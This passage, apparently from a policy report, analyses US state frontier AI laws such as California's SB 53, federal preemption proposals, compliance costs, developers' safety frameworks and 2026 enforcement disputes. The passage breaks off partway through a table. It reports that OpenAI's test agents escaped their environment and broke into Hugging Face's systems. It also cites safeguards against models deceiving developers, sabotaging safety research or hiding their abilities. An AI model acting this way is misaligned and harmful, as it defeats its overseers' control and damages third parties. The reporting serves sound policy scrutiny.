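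A more plausible commercial motive for Anthropic is that SB 53 required its large competitors to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic already published one before the bill passed, so the law cost it relatively little. Anthropic said it endorsed the bill because, without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs. Either motive would lead it to support the bill, so its lobbying can't show which mattered more.

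Regulatory capture would be a greater danger under a law that required approval before release. Sacks predicted "long queues" of models waiting for tests. A large developer could keep selling its older models during the wait, but a startup whose only model was in the queue would have nothing to sell. Such a law would therefore favor incumbents unless it exempted small developers or required quick testing of their models.

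## Differing state laws and the case for one federal rule

A company that operates in several states may have to comply with several AI laws. The Trump administration and many business groups argue that this patchwork is hardest on small firms and that one federal rule should replace it. The cost of the patchwork to a firm depends on how many of the laws cover it and how much of the work of complying with one law also counts toward the others.

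### How cost grows with the number of states

Suppose that complying with one state's law costs F, and that a share o of that work also satisfies each further law. A firm covered by k such laws pays

F × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − o)].

Complying with the first law costs the full F, and each further law adds only the cost of the work that is new. The table shows the totals if F is $50,000.

| Number of laws | 90% overlap | 50% overlap | 20% overlap |
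|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| 5 | $70,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| 50 | $295,000 | $1,275,000 | $2,010,000 |

If one federal law that also cost $50,000 replaced five state laws, the firm would save $20,000 at 90% overlap and $160,000 at 20%.

The formula probably overstates the cost of 50 laws, because the fiftieth is likely to repeat a requirement from one of the first 49. But it leaves out the cost of monitoring 50 legislatures for changes, which a firm would have even if every law turned out the same. Two laws also overlap when the same work satisfies both, even if their wording differs. For example, a company that reports every incident by New York's deadline also meets California's longer one.

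For a small business, the cost of complying with each state's law and the number of states whose laws apply to it usually matter more than how much those laws overlap. If the laws exempt the business, its compliance cost is zero, however many states pass them. A restaurant that hires only in Hartford has only Connecticut's law to comply with. A federal rule would save that restaurant money only if it required less than Connecticut's law does, and the saving would then come from deregulation rather than uniformity.

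### Why frontier laws overlap more than laws on use

Lawyers disagree about whether the state frontier laws are a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national compliance standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same act as adding to "an emerging patchwork." The laws' definitions and most of the required documents match, but the Illinois audit adds new work.

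The illustrative budget for a developer that complies with all three laws is $10 million a year: $6 million for staff and lawyers, $2 million for the audit and $1 million for each of two state fees. If the same staff and lawyers serve all three states, California's law alone would cost $6 million. New York would add only its $1 million fee, an overlap of 83%, and Illinois would add $3 million, an overlap of 50%, even though most of its text is the same as California's. A single federal law with an audit and no fee would cost about $8 million, saving this developer about a fifth of its compliance budget.

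Laws on the use of AI overlap less because their coverage differs. An employer might read every job application but give weight to a software score. Connecticut's rules apply if the score "meaningfully alters the outcome", and Colorado's if the software materially influences the decision. California's privacy rules probably wouldn't apply, because they cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, and they exempt most small firms anyway.

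The duties also differ between states. A company with 20 employees that hires in both Connecticut and Colorado could reuse much of its notice to applicants, but it would have extra work in Colorado, which imposes duties after a rejection, such as human review. Connecticut's act has no equivalent. The patchwork argument is reasonable for small firms that hire or sell in several states, but the laws that support it regulate the use of AI rather than frontier development.

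### State duties that a federal rule could satisfy

Legislators in the states with frontier AI laws anticipated a federal rule. California may accept standards set by federal laws, regulations or guidance documents in place of its own incident reporting rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The Illinois clause is broader. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency agency must designate equivalent federal requirements for incident reports, catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits. A developer that declares its intent to rely on one of these requirements, and meets it, counts as complying with the matching part of the Illinois act. In the formula, such a clause raises the overlap to nearly 100% for the duties it covers without preempting state law.

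These clauses help only if there is a federal standard to designate. The closest candidate in 2026 was a voluntary framework, set up by a June executive order, for companies that choose to give the government early access. According to CSIS, the White House had considered requiring a government review before release after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because it could find software vulnerabilities. The California and Illinois clauses accept guidance documents, so a voluntary framework might qualify if its contents were equivalent. But a framework about testing would not replace a duty to report incidents.

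### Reverse federalism

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). When Congress didn't act, the company began lobbying large states to pass matching laws. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* quotes him as wanting big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice.

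In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wants every state to require a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. California and New York don't yet require audits, so the states have not fully converged even on OpenAI's list. Lehane warns that further additions would divert developers' resources, "especially at start-ups and small companies," but the laws he is discussing exempt startups from nearly all of their requirements.

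Making state laws match can also weaken them. Lehane told Politico that he modeled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely considered those laws giveaways, particularly because people couldn't sue over violations. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI said OpenAI had watered down New York's law by pressing the governor to align it with California's. But he had expected the company to ask Illinois to copy those two laws, and he was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed a bill that went further by including audits.

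### The small-business argument in Washington

Opponents of state AI laws have asked Congress to override them since 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, at first contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, which the Senate removed by a vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* counts at least two failed attempts by the end of the year, including one that would have made federal funds conditional on states not enforcing their AI laws.

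President Trump then issued *Executive Order 14365* (December 11, 2025), in which he argued that state-by-state regulation "makes compliance more challenging, particularly for start-ups" because it creates 50 different regimes. The order included no estimate of the cost. California was then the only state that had enacted a frontier law, and New York's governor signed one eight days later. The only state law Trump criticized by name in the order was Colorado's, which regulates the use of AI.

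The order set several agencies to work:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce list comes out.
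- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output.

The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeats the sentence about startups word for word. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the government has to sue and persuade a court to block a state law, because Congress has passed no statute that preempts it.

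In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 AI act, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). This was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarizes the department's complaint as a claim under the Equal Protection Clause that the act compelled discrimination by race, sex and religion. The complaint was not about compliance costs. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court ruled on the claim. No federal suit against a frontier law appears to have followed by early December 2026.

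The threat of litigation did not deter other states. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning. Illinois enacted its frontier law in July.

### What a federal law would replace

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. The proposal also called for grants, tax incentives and technical help for small businesses that adopt AI.

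The ban on regulating development would override the frontier laws, but it would not directly help a firm that only uses AI. A separate provision, under which states could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything lawful without it, would be more useful to small firms. Hiring is lawful without AI, so an employer could argue that the provision blocks Connecticut's notice requirement. Congress or the courts would have to decide whether a one-page notice is an undue burden.

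Members of both parties soon produced bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted what she called "one federal rulebook for AI", while House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect states' power to regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state law for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A guide from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal standard and ask to see developers' confidential filings.

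The draft left most state laws on the use of AI alone. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the draft could preempt the three frontier laws but not, for example, state laws on companion chatbots. The sponsors narrowed the preemption further in a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. According to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks it addresses and leaves states' authority over privacy and consumer protection intact. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

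The FRONTIER Act would require model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters said that tying coverage to large research budgets would let "smaller innovators" spend their time on new technology, but the state frontier laws already spare those firms almost all the same work. The bill would not change the duties of a 20-person employer in Connecticut and Colorado, because that employer's costs come from laws the bill leaves in place.

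Entrepreneurs' groups have made a similar mistake about who pays for compliance. In *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), the Center for American Entrepreneurship objected to the Illinois bill because nobody yet had the infrastructure for credible audits. The lack of infrastructure is a serious problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the group names, but few of the startups it speaks for will ever need an auditor.

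Senators have discussed much stronger rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between the majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state AI laws. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December.

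### The interstate commerce argument

Even without a federal statute, states may not burden interstate commerce too heavily. Courts have inferred this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between states. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) set out the case against state AI laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz.

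Courts have read the Constitution's Commerce Clause to limit state laws in three ways. A state may not discriminate against companies from elsewhere, which few AI bills do. It may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test called *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case. And it may not control conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. Courts still sometimes apply the third limit by itself. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of insulin sales in other states.

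Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI laws fail the second and third tests. A developer could train a model in Seattle, publish its weights, and face liability in New York because a stranger deployed the model there. They believe startups have the fewest ways to avoid such costs because startups can't easily keep a product out of one state or charge customers more.

The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Farmers could follow the rule everywhere, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there, and the Court held that compliance costs alone did not make the law invalid. Four dissenting justices would have struck it down, partly because it raised prices by 9.2%. The illustrative price increase for a large frontier developer's customers was much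 smaller, at 0.2%, so a disclosure law for frontier developers should be fairly safe from a challenge based on cost.

AI differs from pork in that nobody would train a separate frontier model for California. A state rule about how to build a model would therefore apply in practice to the whole country, which helps the challengers' case. But the current frontier laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, which they can do without changing their models. Perault and Ramaswamy were also writing about the stricter 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, which the state has since replaced. Their argument would be stronger against a law like California's proposed AB 1, which would let one state suspend the training of a model used everywhere.

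The First Amendment may be a greater threat to disclosure laws. Perault and Ramaswamy point to recent decisions in which a federal appeals court found that similar disclosure rules for social media burdened free speech. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to look for AI laws with the same problem.

Under one proposal, Congress would govern the national market for AI models, while states would police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination. Oddly, this would leave states in charge of the laws that small employers actually have to follow.

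### The case for keeping state laws

Expertise is a better argument for a federal frontier rule. Lehane points out that only the federal government has the classified information and specialists to test a model for national security risks. Few supporters of state laws would disagree, and many want a federal law too. The dispute is about whether a federal law should replace the state laws or add to them.

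On September 23, 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems immediately. According to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026), New York's Letitia James led the group, which included Oklahoma's Republican attorney general. They wrote after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI repository Hugging Face. They argued that developers' incentives make them unlikely to prevent such harms quickly enough on their own.

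In their letter, the attorneys general asked for expert federal oversight of safety tests, government investigations of AI incidents with public findings, safety leaders shielded from profit pressures, and safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. They insisted that a federal law leave state AI laws intact and be enforceable by state officials. They have an obvious interest in keeping their own powers, but a second enforcer is useful if federal priorities change. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft had offered states a share in enforcement for a similar reason.

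States can also revise their laws more easily than Congress can. CSIS calls the states test beds for federal policy because the strictest proposals failed, more moderate ones became law, and Congress can copy what worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, adds that state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees on the change.

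The group considers SB 53 "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. The law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and it sets no minimum standard for those commitments. The statute itself does not require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale to reduce that risk. No agency can change the definitions as the technology advances, or act in an emergency. Governor Newsom admitted that the law "does a little, not enough."

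These objections are strongest against a federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode everything else. The proposals in Congress go further, since the FRONTIER Act includes audits and the Senate negotiators want a duty of care and the power to block a release. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill for preempting state safeguards without giving whistleblowers a way to report violations, which California's law provides.

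A federal law that left the state laws in place would add another set of duties for large developers. If it overlapped with SB 53 by 90%, the developer with a $6 million California budget would pay an extra $600,000 a year. Illinois's equivalence clause would let that developer use one federal audit to satisfy both governments, saving the $2 million cost of a second audit.

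## What developers published and changed under the laws

Premise 4 of the small-business argument is that the laws do not make developers' conduct safer by enough to justify the cost. To test it, we need to know which changes developers would not have made without the laws. A developer might publish a safety document anyway to keep a promise made at an international summit, to follow European rules, or to satisfy its staff and customers. California's law was the only one of the three main frontier laws in force during 2026, so the evidence is mostly a comparison of what developers published before and after January of that year.

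### What developers had already published

Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, a month before California's law took effect, twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

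Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, since Brookings also writes that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold, while other analysts estimate that some do. The five companies Brookings names had all published a framework before the law took effect, as had xAI, Amazon and Nvidia. None of the developers usually named as covered published its first framework in 2026.

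SB 53 is unlikely to be the reason the companies named above published early, because the bill did not require a published safety protocol until its July 2025 version. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments and still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of the companies named above was on that list. The threat of SB 1047 a year earlier may have encouraged them to publish.

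European rules complicate the comparison further. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, that asks them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California also requires developers to publish their framework and sets a fine for breaking it. A company that revised its framework in early 2026 therefore had at least two legal reasons to do so.

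The law might also have kept some developers from taking their frameworks down. CSIS describes a political climate that turned against safety rules after Seoul, as international meetings moved on to investment and adoption. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. If the law did keep frameworks public, it had an effect even though nothing appeared to change. Nobody can observe what those developers would have done without it, but this reading of the evidence is the most favorable to the law's supporters.

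### What each company changed

The change easiest to attribute to California's law is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before the law took effect. It is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic has had since 2023. The appendix to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, compares the two documents. The compliance framework covers harms that include more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. These figures nearly match those in the statute, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the framework calls these harms "systemic" risks, the European term, so Anthropic probably wrote it for both governments.

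Anthropic's compliance framework is weakest on the company's internal use of its models. It applies mainly to models released to customers. It may also cover some internal uses, but others fall under separate processes that Anthropic was still developing when it last updated the document in March 2026. California's law requires developers to explain how they handle the risk from internal use, which is also the risk that outsiders are least able to check.

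OpenAI's main policy, the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage but hurt nobody would be 20 times California's threshold but well below OpenAI's. OpenAI had not rewritten the policy in the law's first five months, but this doesn't show that it broke the law, because it could cover the difference in another document, as Anthropic did.

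xAI's framework is also older than the law, from August 2025. It counts events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only if they involve weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, criticized xAI for not specifying what it would do if a model crossed one of its thresholds. Seven months later the institute's reviewers made the same complaint about the same document.

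Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with adding manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and internal deployment. Meta's new version covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Either company may have had California in mind, particularly Google when it wrote about internal use, but neither document points to California as clearly as Anthropic's figures do. Google gives no number for the harm it considers severe, and Meta sorts risks into moderate, high and critical by description alone.

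The table shows the documents that the institute's reviewers had on June 3, 2026, and the grades they gave for this part of the index.

| Developer | Main documents | Grade for frameworks | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework (updated March 2026) | B− | Few numerical thresholds; weaker commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | C+ | Leadership can override the safety advisory group |
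| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | C | Unclear who can halt a release; no independent audit |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025); Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | C− | Undisclosed thresholds; board has no power over releases |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | D | No defined decision-maker or oversight body |

The index doesn't grade Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, so there is no comparable picture of what they changed.

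Some of the law's effects would be changes to documents and public statements rather than new safety measures. In October 2025 the law firm ZwillGen advised large developers that they would have to compile their policies into one framework, make their documents more specific, and take more care over public statements, since misleading ones could now lead to civil liability. Anthropic's compliance framework fits that description. The company's lawyers and safety staff had to do real work to produce it, but the framework alone doesn't show that Anthropic trained or tested any model differently.

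Any effect on the reports that developers publish with new models is even harder to see. The largest developers already published system cards, and the institute had noted in December 2025 that more companies were testing for extreme risks. The reports still varied widely the following summer. Google's were less detailed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and xAI published no data on whether its model could automate AI research. None of the nine companies in the index had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm. California's law requires large developers to summarize the assessments they made, so a company can skip this trial and still comply.

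### What independent reviewers found

The best measurement from before the law is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025. They scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

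The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since airlines have had decades to develop theirs. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use, but California's law doesn't require them to.

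Most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. The researchers noted that it remained legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found much the same weaknesses six months after the law took effect. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average of those grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01, Meta with 1.32 and xAI with 0.65. The reviewers wrote that thresholds were still rarely numerical and independent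 oversight still weak.

The two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks. The institute also has a position in the policy debate, and one of its seven graders founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047. Both assessments rely largely on companies' own disclosures. Still, reviewers who favor regulation would have had good reason to report progress under a new law if they had seen any.

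The grades allow a crude comparison between American companies and Chinese ones, which have little reason to follow California's law. Between the institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, Anthropic's and Google's stayed the same, and OpenAI's and xAI's fell. Among three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud's grade stayed the same, while Z.ai's and DeepSeek's fell. The American companies did slightly better, but eight companies are too few to draw much from. The overall grade also covers matters outside the law, such as military contracts, and the institute added two indicators and a new grader between editions.

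There is less public evidence about whistleblower channels. By June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers scored even the leading companies at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. SB 53 addresses investigations by requiring monthly updates to the person who made the report. But developers don't have to publish their procedures, so they may have improved them without the reviewers knowing.

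### Anthropic's weaker commitment to pause

A disclosure law allows a developer to change its safety commitments. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. Under the new policy, it would only consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

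California's law lets a developer revise its published commitments if it also publishes a justification, which the state can't reject. The duty to explain is still useful, because SaferAI's researchers had complained that without change logs, outsiders couldn't tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

Even this duty may not have applied. Anthropic had put its commitments under the law in the compliance framework, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The two documents also use the term "catastrophic risk" differently, with the scaling policy reserving it for extremes such as threats to human existence. If a court treated only the compliance framework as enforceable under the law, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge without giving the state a reason. A developer can therefore limit the legal document to its safest promises and put its most ambitious ones in a voluntary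 policy, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still limit what it could say about either document.

Voluntary policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025. Four more followed between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 came after those. Frequent revision can be reasonable when models change every few months, but a customer or official who wants to know what Anthropic has promised has to check which version applies.

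The test for the law's good effects has to apply to its bad ones too, and competition explains the weaker pledges across the industry without SB 53. The institute's reviewers found retreats similar to Anthropic's at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In April 2025, well before California's law existed, OpenAI's framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The fines may have added to the pressure, since a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less, and Anthropic's change came just after the fines became possible.

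### Anthropic's training delay

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

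The stated reasons do not include any state law. The essay mentions SB 53 only in its list of what legislation should require. None of the three laws requires a developer to delay training until its security is good enough.

Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that moving researchers to safety work is also costly. Because of these drawbacks, the delay is better evidence of a change in conduct than any document discussed above, but it is evidence of voluntary action.

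Amodei's explanation is a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and competitors that lose those recruits become interested in the practice. If he is right, the labor market can produce some of the changes that legislators want. But he thinks this isn't enough, and proposes laws on risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', limits on AI improving itself, and the pace of development.

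Possible future laws may have partly motivated Anthropic's measures. Amodei describes the measures as first steps toward following the legislation he proposes, and Governor Newsom had proposed much stricter rules for California twelve days before the essay appeared. A company has reason to prepare for rules it expects, or to set an example if it wants to influence them. Either would be an effect of the threat of regulation rather than of SB 53.

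Earlier slowdowns in 2026 were also voluntary. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". California's current law doesn't require developers to tell the public when they start training a model, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the six weeks.

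### Whether it helps to write down existing practice

Supporters and critics of the frontier laws largely agree that the laws turn existing practice into legal duties, but they disagree about how valuable that is. In its October 2026 comparison of the three states, AEI counts holding developers to their existing safety commitments as an advantage of the laws. This endorsement is somewhat persuasive because AEI has been skeptical of other AI legislation, including the original RAISE Act. Brookings similarly argues that SB 53 replaced self-regulation with concrete duties and penalties.

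Anthropic's pause pledge shows the limit of this argument. The law can hold a company to its current framework, but not to promises the company has since removed. It does stop a developer from publishing a strict framework while its engineers follow a looser one, at least if someone discovers the discrepancy.

The November 2026 Carnegie report on which Ziosi worked makes a different case for SB 53, treating the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks to better inform later policy. On this view, the law could succeed even if no developer had yet changed its behavior, provided that officials learned something from the frameworks, incident reports and confidential summaries. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and aims to guide how California carries it out. It says the state still has to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for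 AI that automates AI research.

The writers know the subject unusually well, and some have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind SB 53, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the California emergency office that receives developers' filings, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. People who helped design a policy or will administer it are likely to judge its prospects generously, though that doesn't make their analysis wrong. The public also can't yet check the claim about evidence, because the summaries on internal use are confidential and the state's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027.

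Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It scores the text of SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, on a four-level scale, and finds only partial or vague alignment. Its main objection is that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions when it should require them to demonstrate that their models are safe. SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because it included audits and a ban on some releases. The analysis appeared less than two weeks after the law took effect, so it doesn't cover how companies responded. But the later reviews found gaps consistent with its criticisms, particularly the lack of independent checks.

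Amodei, whose company Anthropic endorsed SB 53, wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November he wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that even Anthropic's safety practices remain "woefully inadequate". If that is correct, a law that made every developer match the best developer's practices would still leave much of the risk.

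Holding companies to their commitments also depends on someone noticing when they break them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expected this to be left to journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious attorney general.

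## Incidents, investigations and enforcement in 2026

About six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Five months later, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that the law didn't require a report. These two cases provide most of the public evidence on how the law works when something goes wrong.

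### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If the group was right, OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

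OpenAI replied that the safeguards didn't apply. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and called the sentence in the safety report a clarification.

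This defense works only if the framework requires both conditions and the model lacked autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode disputed that reading of the framework, writing that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me." OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment to assess autonomy, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

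OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence to the framework before the release to clarify its meaning, and publishing a justification for the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. OpenAI had apparently still not rewritten the framework by June, months after calling its wording ambiguous.

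A court would have to decide how much freedom a company has to interpret its own promises. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework, so an honest misreading wouldn't obviously excuse OpenAI. But if judges accepted any plausible reading, developers would have even more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to have become public by early December. The state's lawyers may have accepted OpenAI's reading or decided the case was too weak to bring, or they may still be working on it.

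### Why the Hugging Face breach did not require a report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Legislators wrote the frontier laws partly to address the danger of an AI system acting outside its developer's control. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services nevertheless told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

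The law has four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach clearly falls outside three of them.

| Kind of incident | What makes it reportable | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
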